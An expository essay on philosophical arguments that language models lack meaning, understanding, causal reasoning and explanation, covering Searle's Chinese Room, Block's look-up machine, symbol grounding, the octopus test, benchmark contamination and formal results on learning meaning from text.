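# Arguments that language models lack meaning, understanding, causal reasoning and explanation, and the replies to them

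## What language models are, and what is denied of them

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models and can hold conversations, write software and solve hard mathematics. Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites the gold-medal standard that models reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Critics hold that such systems nonetheless mean nothing by their words, understand nothing, and cannot reason about causes or explain anything. The field has been divided on this for years. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, reports that about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, agreed that a model trained on text alone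 could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### How a language model is made

The network does not handle words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words; one common scheme, in Keller and Eisenmann's example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

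P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A good model gives "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

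Pretraining produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as very capable but hardly useful, since it continues text plausibly without reliably following instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on sample prompts with good responses, and then on human raters' rankings of several responses to the same prompt. Both steps change the weights that pretraining set, so post-training does not place a removable filter over a neutral core. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, counts the belief that it does among the common errors.

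Reasoning models go through one more stage of training. Developers give them problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that end correctly, so that the model gets better at writing out intermediate steps before it answers. A model that must answer at once has only a single pass through its layers to compute the answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite proofs that one pass is too little for many problems that need a sequence of operations. Each written step gives the model another pass, which can use the earlier results.

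"It just predicts the next word" thus accurately describes the goal of pretraining. This does not show that it also describes what the finished model does, and Millière and Buckner call inferring one from the other the "redescription fallacy". The product people use may also differ from the model inside it. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which gave an older model, Codex, access to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark (a fixed set of questions with agreed answers), while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

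### Four denials, at three strengths

Critics who deny that language models have meaning claim that a model's words are about nothing. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in 2025 that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Lupyan (2025) quotes this line in *Large language models have learned to use language* and rejects it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give one of the clearest statements of the case against understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they set out to refute it. On that view, a model has tallied on a vast scale which words tend to follow which, and has no grasp of the concepts, facts or principles behind the patterns.

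The argument that language models lack causal reasoning starts from the difference between correlation and causation. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't start one. Keller and Eisenmann report the worry that a system trained only on correlations may have no way to acquire causal knowledge. Those who deny that models can explain argue that a model can predict what comes next without being able to say why, just as an old harbour's tide tables give the hour of high water but contain nothing about the Moon's gravity.

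One can accept some of these denials and reject others. A philosopher may grant that a model answers causal questions correctly and still hold that its words refer to nothing. The versions of each denial also vary widely in strength.

| | No such system could have it | Present systems lack it | They have it, but not as humans do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Text alone offers no route from words to things | Today's models lack the senses or the intentions that would tie their words to things | Their words get meaning from their relations to other words, or from the people who wrote the training text |
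| Understanding | Handling symbols by rule never amounts to understanding | Models match patterns and fail when a familiar task changes | Their understanding is real but patchy, and rests on unfamiliar mechanisms |
| Causal reasoning | Observation alone cannot settle what an action would bring about | Models repeat causal facts from their training text and fail on new cases | They reason about causes that people have described, without having experimented themselves |
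| Explanation | A pure predictor has no stake in why anything happens | Models write fluent explanations that do not hold up | They explain, but by routes that differ from a scientist's |

Arguments that no language model could have a given capacity rely on facts about the objective, data and architecture that are available before any training run. Some of these arguments succeed. Millière and Buckner note that, according to complexity theory, the transformer, the dominant design, cannot perform certain computations unless engineers change the design or the way they run it. A single system with the capacity would refute the claim that none could have it, provided that the two sides could agree on how to recognise it.

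Claims about present systems rest on tests of trained models, and they become outdated quickly. Many of the published experiments tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2023. A failure found in those models supports a claim about the models of late 2026 only if someone has found it again in newer ones. Keller and Eisenmann add that critics often treat a capacity as all or nothing, and so conclude from a few failures that a model lacks it entirely.

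The weakest version is barely a denial, since it concedes the capacity and disputes only its likeness to ours. Lin grants models "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not the embodied, experiential kind. Beckmann and Queloz find mechanisms that deserve to be called understanding alongside memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb in the same model. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that neural networks have a "fractured understanding". They capture real regularities, he says, but in variables that match the natural ones poorly, and in many local pieces where a scientist would want a few general principles. His cases come mostly from geometry, algebra and games. He sets language models aside as a harder problem, because one must first ask whether they understand language and then whether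 that gives them any understanding of the world.

### Does S understand T?

Much of the disagreement over understanding comes from leaving the question vague. Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose in *Machine understanding* (2026) that the question should always be "Does S understand T?", where S is a particular system and T is a particular target. The answer can change with either. S might be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with a search engine attached, or the model together with the person who writes its prompts. T might be English syntax, tort law, or a patient's anxiety.

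It also depends on what one takes understanding to be. Chen and colleagues distinguish two families of account. On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to make predictions about it, solve problems involving it, and say what would follow if conditions were different. On a model-based account, it means having the right internal representation, such as a world model, which preserves the structure of the thing and guides behaviour. Either account can also require a causal history that connects the system to the target in the right way. For example, a system's states may be about strawberries because strawberries helped to produce them, either directly or through photographs and the people who labelled them. Another possible requirement is conscious experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't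 experienced love, even if she knows the word.

Chen and colleagues test the accounts on two hypothetical systems. Each takes a time in seconds and returns how far an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of observations. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so it returns 19.6 metres for two seconds. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets some real falls wrong that LOOK-UP gets right. On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. The question is which system understands falling objects more deeply.

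If understanding consists in performance on this test, LOOK-UP ranks above EQUATION. But few defenders of an ability-based account would accept this test as sufficient, because the ability they care about extends to new cases. LOOK-UP can't give the distance after 2.5 seconds, because that time is missing from its table, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. The ranking therefore depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose LOOK-UP is right whenever its table has an entry and wrong otherwise. Its score of 83% then means that 83% of the questions had entries. On another test where fewer than 76% did, EQUATION would score higher if its accuracy stayed at 76%.

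A model-based account ranks EQUATION higher whatever the scores, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. Freeborn's version is stricter. He holds that understanding requires compressing the regularities of the target, so a system that merely memorises its data understands nothing, because it has compressed nothing. The difficulty for a model-based account is saying which internal properties count towards understanding. They must at least contribute to the system's performance, since a student whose brain somehow encodes Newton's law, but who misapplies it every time, is a poor candidate for understanding it.

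The two systems are harder to rank if understanding requires a certain kind of causal history. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to real objects falling through air, and one might credit it with a narrow understanding of those falls, though hardly of gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION got its formula, so people who imagine different origins may rank the two differently. If understanding requires conscious experience, there is no obvious way to rank them. Chen and colleagues suspect that this requirement still influences how people react to Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person answers Chinese messages from a rule book without knowing the language.

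Language models are not literally LOOK-UP. They memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount. Ordinary training can also turn something like LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network that has long done little except memorise its examples abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, as one would expect if a compact rule were replacing a long list. The textbook cases are small networks learning arithmetic, which are very different from an assistant.

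### What a score is evidence of

The two systems also illustrate the difference between what constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it. Performance can constitute understanding only on an ability-based account. On a model-based account, a test score is indirect evidence of what is inside the system. Even researchers who think of understanding as an ability usually mean a broader ability than answering the questions on the test, and they treat the score as a sample of it.

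Chen and colleagues take the bar exam as their example. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored in the top 10%. A high score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because examiners know what else graduates who pass can normally do. Nobody knew as much about GPT-4, so its score is weaker evidence of understanding. Anyone who wants to draw the stronger conclusion has to show that the score indicates the same abilities in GPT-4. It also follows that an exam result alone could not answer a critic who thinks understanding requires conscious experience.

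Researchers can study a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Van Duijn and colleagues separate three levels of evidence: what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information. For every capacity they review, most of the evidence is behavioural. Evidence that a model uses the information is the strongest kind and the rarest, partly because it requires access to the model's weights, which confines most of the work to small models and narrow tasks.

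### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long distinguished between what a person can do and how well they do it on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf restate this distinction without assuming anything specific to humans. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while nerves can make a competent student perform badly.

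Both things happen with language models, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers almost always use the distinction to discount successes and seldom to discount failures. In one of their examples, an experimenter testing grammar can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or can simply check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly, a skill the test was not about. In another case, people had outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better. A reasoning model can also fail a problem when it is allowed few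 intermediate steps and solve it when it is allowed more.

This defence is easy to abuse, because one can always imagine an obstacle that hid a competence. It is credible in these cases because experimenters identified the obstacle, removed it, and saw performance rise.

Studies of small networks learning modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) show that a system can have a competence and still perform poorly. After a network has formed a general method of adding, its memorised answers continue to interfere, and it does poorly on new sums until further training removes those answers. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against requiring the general method to be the one humans use. An unfamiliar algorithm counts as competence at addition if it handles new sums, whereas a table of memorised sums does not count because it fails on them.

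### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies of them in a model's training data, is a close counterpart of the student's cheating. Since pretraining takes in much of the public internet, any published test could end up in the training data. In 2024 one team found that GPT-4 matched people on classic tests of tracking what others believe, but critics objected that those tests were probably in its training data. Keller and Eisenmann report that when other researchers wrote new tests, GPT-4 still beat chance but scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

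Newer models still have this problem. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming since its release in August 2024, asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. The Decoder, a news site, names GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview among them. A score on the benchmark can therefore overstate a model's ability. It can also understate it, because at least 59.4% of the often-failed problems that OpenAI examined had defective tests that rejected working solutions.

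*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models' scores on original questions and on paraphrases of them, and finds that contamination raises scores fairly evenly and rarely changes how the models rank. Contamination therefore matters less for choosing between two models than for claiming that a model matches people, or has a capacity at all, because those claims depend on the absolute score.

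Removing exact copies does not solve this problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers trained models on questions that matched test items in substance but not in wording. Scores rose on those items and on others from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training set, but not on related benchmarks. A question can therefore be new to a model and still be a poor test of generalisation if the model has already learned the benchmark's style.

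## The argument that following rules or predicting words is not understanding

Better tests would not satisfy every critic. In the best-known argument against machine understanding, the philosopher John Searle assumes that the machine's answers are perfect. He directed the argument at a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, although the story does not state this. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

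### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, and he follows rules in English for matching symbols by shape to decide which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he returns answers. In time his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and from outside the two sets of answers seem equally good. He understands the English stories but, he says, not a word of the Chinese ones.

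Searle's target is "strong AI", the view that a computer running the right program thereby has a mind. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts the core of his case roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
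3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 he gave a more general version, in which "syntax" means the form of symbols and "semantics" means what they are about:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not enough to produce minds.

The room is meant to support the third premise. The philosopher David Chalmers answered with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. His point is that a recipe does nothing on its own, but following it sets off physical processes, as does running a program. Searle had already replied to this in 1980 that the same program can run on a computer, on a system of water pipes or in an English speaker's head,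 so any special powers that one of those materials has do not come from the program. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the pipes or the English speaker might produce understanding by running the program.

If Searle's argument works against Schank's program, it also works against today's language models. Everything a model computes is arithmetic, which a person with enough paper and time could do without knowing what the numbers stood for. But the argument applies equally to any other program, including a perfect simulation of a human brain, so it isn't specific to predicting words. A benchmark score couldn't refute it, because Searle already assumes the machine would score perfectly.

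### The replies

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he is only part of a system that does, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. If someone insists that the man now contains a second subsystem that speaks Chinese, Searle replies that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

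Searle's argument is weakest where it infers that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man himself doesn't. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve one. David Cole imagines someone outside sending in the Chinese for "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers don't describe Searle, and his memories and opinions have no part in producing them. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, Cole argues, it is a distinct mind that the running program creates, and Searle's ignorance is no evidence against its existence. Still, Searle can fairly reply that the only reason anyone has given for believing in this second mind is that the answers are good, and he disputes that good answers are enough.

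According to the robot reply, a computer confined to a room can't know what its words mean, but one that controlled a robot with cameras and limbs could. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and has only more symbols to match. He also notes that people who make this reply concede his main point, that handling symbols is not sufficient for understanding. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man with a rule book is a poor causal link between a word and the world, which hardly shows that every link would be as poor. In *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* (1991), Stevan Harnad proposed a "Total Turing Test", which requires a machine to match everything people can do with their bodies as well as with words. He thinks this test is immune to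 Searle's argument, but adds that no such test can guarantee that a body has a mind.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that "syntax but no semantics" was arguably true of the programs of 1980 but is false now. A trained model represents each word by a long list of numbers, in effect a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Words with similar meanings lie close together, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Models that also take in images can connect the word "apple" with a picture of an apple. This description is roughly right, but it does not refute Searle, because he could work out those lists of numbers by hand, and the picture would reach him as more numbers. The essay's argument succeeds only if meaning consists in relations among words, or between words and things, of the kind a computer can have, and Searle denies this.

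In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies each neuron firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

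Zenon Pylyshyn posed a problem for Searle's view. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You would go on talking just as you do now, but if Searle is right you would eventually stop meaning anything by it, and it is hard to say when. Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt the intuition that the pipes don't understand. They imagine someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet oscillates far too slowly to make visible light. Imagining a man turning valves may be an equally bad way to judge what a hundred billion neurons can do. Both examples make it less obvious that the pipes don't understand, though neither shows that they do.

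The other-minds reply is that we know other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so we should conclude the same of a computer that behaves as well. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know it, and he takes the room to show that it must be more than computation with the right output. His position is consistent but hard to accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if two speakers can behave identically in every situation while only one of them understands, then no test can tell them apart, and natural selection could not have favoured the one who understands. Asking the machine does not help either, because its training text contains plenty of examples of both claiming and denying understanding. In 2024, ChatGPT answered that it did understand English words and then, when asked about Searle's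 argument, that it lacked genuine comprehension.

Searle's replies all rest on the view that understanding is a biological product, like milk. He agrees that machines can think, because brains are machines. He also allows that Martians made of different stuff might understand, and compares this question to whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. But he denies that a program could supply the causal powers needed for understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

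But some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a simulated adding machine gives correct sums. Searle would say that it gives marks that we interpret as sums, so the disagreement is over whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. Searle doesn't say which properties of neurons matter, so nobody can check whether a given computer has the powers he requires. Steven Pinker suspects that the important property is the pattern of connections that lets neurons process information, in which case another material with the same pattern might work just as well.

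### Block's look-up machine

Searle reaches the same verdict whichever program the man runs, but in Ned Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the verdict depends on the details of the program. Block discusses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is unimaginably long but finite, because English has a finite number of words. To keep the remarks consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin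 with A, B and C, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

The machine would pass whatever the judge typed. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking behind its replies. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. If Block is right, intelligence is more than the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone says. It also depends on how a machine arrives at its answers, so no purely behavioural test can define it, however long or strict. Block doesn't require an intelligent machine to work as people do, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if psychologists found that their minds ran on quite different principles.

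In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour and can be found without looking at its inner processes. Another objection concerns the machine's size. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, and Daniel Dennett suggested adding the avoidance of this explosion as a condition in the behavioural definition of intelligence. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the condition is about what goes on inside the machine. He also insists that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

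Chen and colleagues think Block's example fits current arguments about "mere retrieval" better than Searle's does. It also leaves more room for evidence. If a machine lacks intelligence because of how it produces its answers, we can investigate whether a language model produces its answers that way.

### Could a language model be such a table?

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. The number of possible strings is

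50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A table with one bit for each string would need 10⁹⁴ bits. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter (a network's parameters are mostly its weights). The estimate counts what a model stores about its particular training data and excludes what it has learned about the process that generated the data. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could memorise 3.6 trillion bits, too few for the table by a factor of more than 10⁸¹.

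The trillion-parameter figure is an extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters. The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits, from models that had learned synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise because there is no rule to learn. These uncertainties make little difference to the argument, because the gap is a factor of 10⁸¹.

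Nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish, so a fairer comparison would count only sensible text, as Block does. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. On the same guess, a table with one bit for each sensible sentence would need nearly 300 times the model's capacity, and a table with one bit for each pair would need 10³⁰ bits. The model could not even store its training text word for word. If that text ran to ten trillion words, the model would have about a third of a bit for each, whereas picking one token from 50,000 without context takes nearly 16 bits.

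So a language model differs from Block's machine in that it must exploit regularities in language. Its sensible replies to new questions are evidence of some process other than looking up the whole exchange, but that process need not be understanding. A file-compression program also exploits regularities, and no one thinks it understands the files. Block saw this problem himself, and suggested that a hybrid might converse about as well as most people do by combining a much smaller table with a bag of tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s. ELIZA looked for keywords and ranked them. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Enough tricks of this kind would save a great deal of memory without making the machine any smarter.

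### "It only predicts the next word"

The modern argument is usually based on a training objective rather than a rule book. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so, according to the argument, predicting tokens is all they do, and that doesn't require understanding. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" (stochastic means governed by chance), and the phrase became a slogan for this kind of scepticism. Millière and Buckner cite the 2021 paper among those that attribute models' abilities to memorisation and shallow pattern matching.

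The argument fails at the word "so". Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this step, the redescription fallacy. It ignores post-training, and it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake is more serious. A critic could get round the first by talking only about base models, or by pointing out that an assistant still produces its answers one token at a time. But even for a base model, the objective defines only what counts as success. Suppose the text contains sums that the model has never seen. To consistently give the right digits a high probability, the network needs some way of working them out. It might use a sound method of addition or a set of rough rules that usually work, and we can't tell which from the fact that it predicts the next token.

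However, a skill is not deep just because it arose from prediction alone. Millière and Buckner note that plausible chess moves from a language model are less impressive once one knows that the training data contained thousands of recorded games. It is a fallacy to rule out a capacity because of the model's training objective, but pointing this out does not show that the model has the capacity.

If "parrot" means a system that only repeats what it has heard, new text from a language model is evidence against the label only when the text is correct and copying a similar passage would have produced an error. Novelty alone is not enough. There are 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, so even a program that shuffled words at random would write something new nearly every time.

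### A better version of the argument

The more careful sceptic described by Millière and Buckner accepts all this and claims that language models interpolate, meaning that they do well on inputs sufficiently like their training examples and become unreliable where those examples give little or no support. Unlike Searle's argument, this claim can be tested. If it is right, a small change in the wording or structure of a familiar task can make a model perform much worse, and researchers have repeatedly found cases where it did.

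The word "like" causes difficulty because almost any success will count as interpolation if the sceptic may choose the measure of similarity afterwards. It is also hard to show that anything lies outside the training data of a model trained on much of the public internet. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling the training data. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words came between the two. A model that had merely learned to match a verb to the nearest noun would have failed. This is extrapolation in a clear sense, but only for a rule of grammar, and it is only weak evidence about whether models grasp the things that sentences describe.

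A sceptic can modify Block's argument by dropping the giant table and holding that a model's processing is still of the wrong kind, a patchwork of memorised fragments and shortcuts too limited to count as understanding. The sceptic then needs some account of what would be enough. Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, perhaps something to do with applying abstract principles to new problems, but he admits that he can't say much more about what richness is. He didn't have to, because his machine was so simple. A language model is a harder case, and one has to look at which principles it applies and how far it can apply them to unfamiliar cases.

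## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Block objects to the way a machine produces its answers, while other critics focus on what a language model has to learn from. Pretraining on text supplies only words, and most words are about things that aren't words. These critics say that however cleverly a model processes its text, nothing in the text can reveal what the words are about.

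### The Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Grounding is the connection between a word and the thing in the world it is about. Suppose you know no Chinese and have to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition contains only other words you don't know, and looking those up eventually leads you back to the word you started with. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

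The example shows that definitions can't teach every word, but not every word needs its own contact with the world. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from one sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and then pick out the first zebra they meet. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Harnad and his co-authors asked how many words a reader must already know in order to learn all the others by definition. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) also asks how those starting words differ from the rest. A model trained only on text seems to start without any of them.

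Harnad expected the starting words to get their meaning through the senses. A system would link "horse" to stored traces of how horses look, and to the features that distinguish horses from other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this connects one internal representation to another but does not explain what makes the stored trace represent horses. They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding, including links from words to sensory images, to other words and to entries in a database. Only one of the five, which they call referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it represents, and they argue that the other four depend on it.

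### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models ("NLU" is natural language understanding). Their argument, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also summarises, runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn only from linguistic form, the observable marks of language.
2. Meaning is the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intentions they serve to express.
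3. No one can learn that relation from form alone.
4. Therefore language models can't learn meaning.

A communicative intention is what a speaker is trying to get across. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want you to shut the window, but you can't tell that from the words alone. Only the third premise needs support, and Bender and Koller support it with a story.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen life on land, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Can it keep this up without A becoming suspicious?

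Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) retells the two hardest tests in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. In one, A builds a catapult for coconuts, sends B detailed instructions and asks what B thinks of it. In the other, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and wants advice at once. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail both tests because it has never come across coconuts, sticks or bears.

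They make two separate claims, that the octopus means nothing by its messages and that it will eventually give itself away. The second is a prediction about behaviour, and it was wrong about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible replies to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Models have improved a great deal since then, and anyone can now get sensible advice from an assistant on both requests. But current assistants are a less clean test than earlier models, because many of them have also learned from images.

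A defender of the octopus story could fairly point out that the octopus heard only two people's messages, while a language model has read about thousands of catapults and bears. But this defence makes success depend on the amount and variety of text, whereas Bender and Koller conclude that a learner with only form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much form it is given.

None of this refutes the claim that the octopus means nothing by its messages. Coelho Mollo and Millière tell a version in which the castaways never notice the switch, and they agree that the messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. Their version is close to Searle's Chinese room, and the octopus's good advice about bears doesn't answer it any more than good Chinese answered Searle.

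### What a text gives away

In another example, Bender and Koller imagine a learner that sees any amount of source code but never sees a program run. They ask whether it could learn to do the work of a compiler, the software that turns source code into something a computer can execute. One objection is that code contains tests. A programmer may write `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which stops the program unless x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold, a learner could work out from enough of them what the equals sign in `x = 3` does.

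Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into mathematics. Let e and e′ be two expressions and κ the text around them. The learner may ask questions of the form:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The answers are always true, and the learner may ask about any expressions, so it gets better information than any real text provides. After a finite number of questions, it must give each expression a representation. A second program, which can't ask questions, then uses the representations of two expressions and a context to determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is always correct, the learner has "emulated" the meanings of the language.

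Emulation is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Merrill and colleagues call such languages strongly transparent, and simple arithmetic is one of them, since 2+6 is 8 in any sum. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order. To represent 2+6, it goes down the list asking whether each string has the same value as 2+6, stops at the first that does, and records that string's position. It always stops, because 2+6 is itself on the list. If the list puts shorter strings first, the search ends at "8", and so does the search for 5+3. Two expressions therefore get the same position exactly when they have the same value.

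The proof fails for languages in which an expression's value can change with the context, as the values of variables do in code and those of pronouns do in English. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a family of small Python programs. Each program defines a function that returns whether n is less than M, then prints the result. The number n varies from program to program, while M is fixed but unknown to the learner, and may be infinite. Suppose the learner checks values of n up to 1,000 and finds each time that the function has the same value as `True`. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the function returns `False` when n is 1,001. However many programs the learner checks, M could be just above the largest n it tried, so no finite number of checks is enough.

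The theorem is sound, but it is weaker evidence against language models than it may seem. The obstacle is an unknown number, which has little to do with the learner's lack of contact with the world. Someone who had watched the same programs run and seen what they printed would be equally unable to tell 1,001 from infinity. The result also requires contexts of unlimited size. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. Their definition also allows no mistakes, a standard that people who understand a language don't meet.

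Real text also differs from the formal model in ways that make the learner's task harder. People lie and make mistakes, and English has words like "that", whose value depends on what the speaker is pointing at. Merrill and colleagues expected their negative result to carry over to natural language, but they didn't prove it. They also granted that if meaning consists in referring to things in the real world, a system without grounding can't have it, whatever it can emulate. Such a system would be like the learner in the arithmetic example, which knows that 2+6 goes with 8 but has learned nothing else about eight.

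Merrill's later work is more favourable to the idea that meaning can be learned from text. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved that a perfect language model's probabilities can be used to work out which sentences entail which, provided that the text's writers followed certain principles of good communication. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Every dog barked" entails "Some dog barked", assuming there are dogs. One of the principles is to avoid redundancy, so a writer who has said that every dog barked has no reason to add that some dog did. An entailed sentence should therefore be unusually unlikely to come next.

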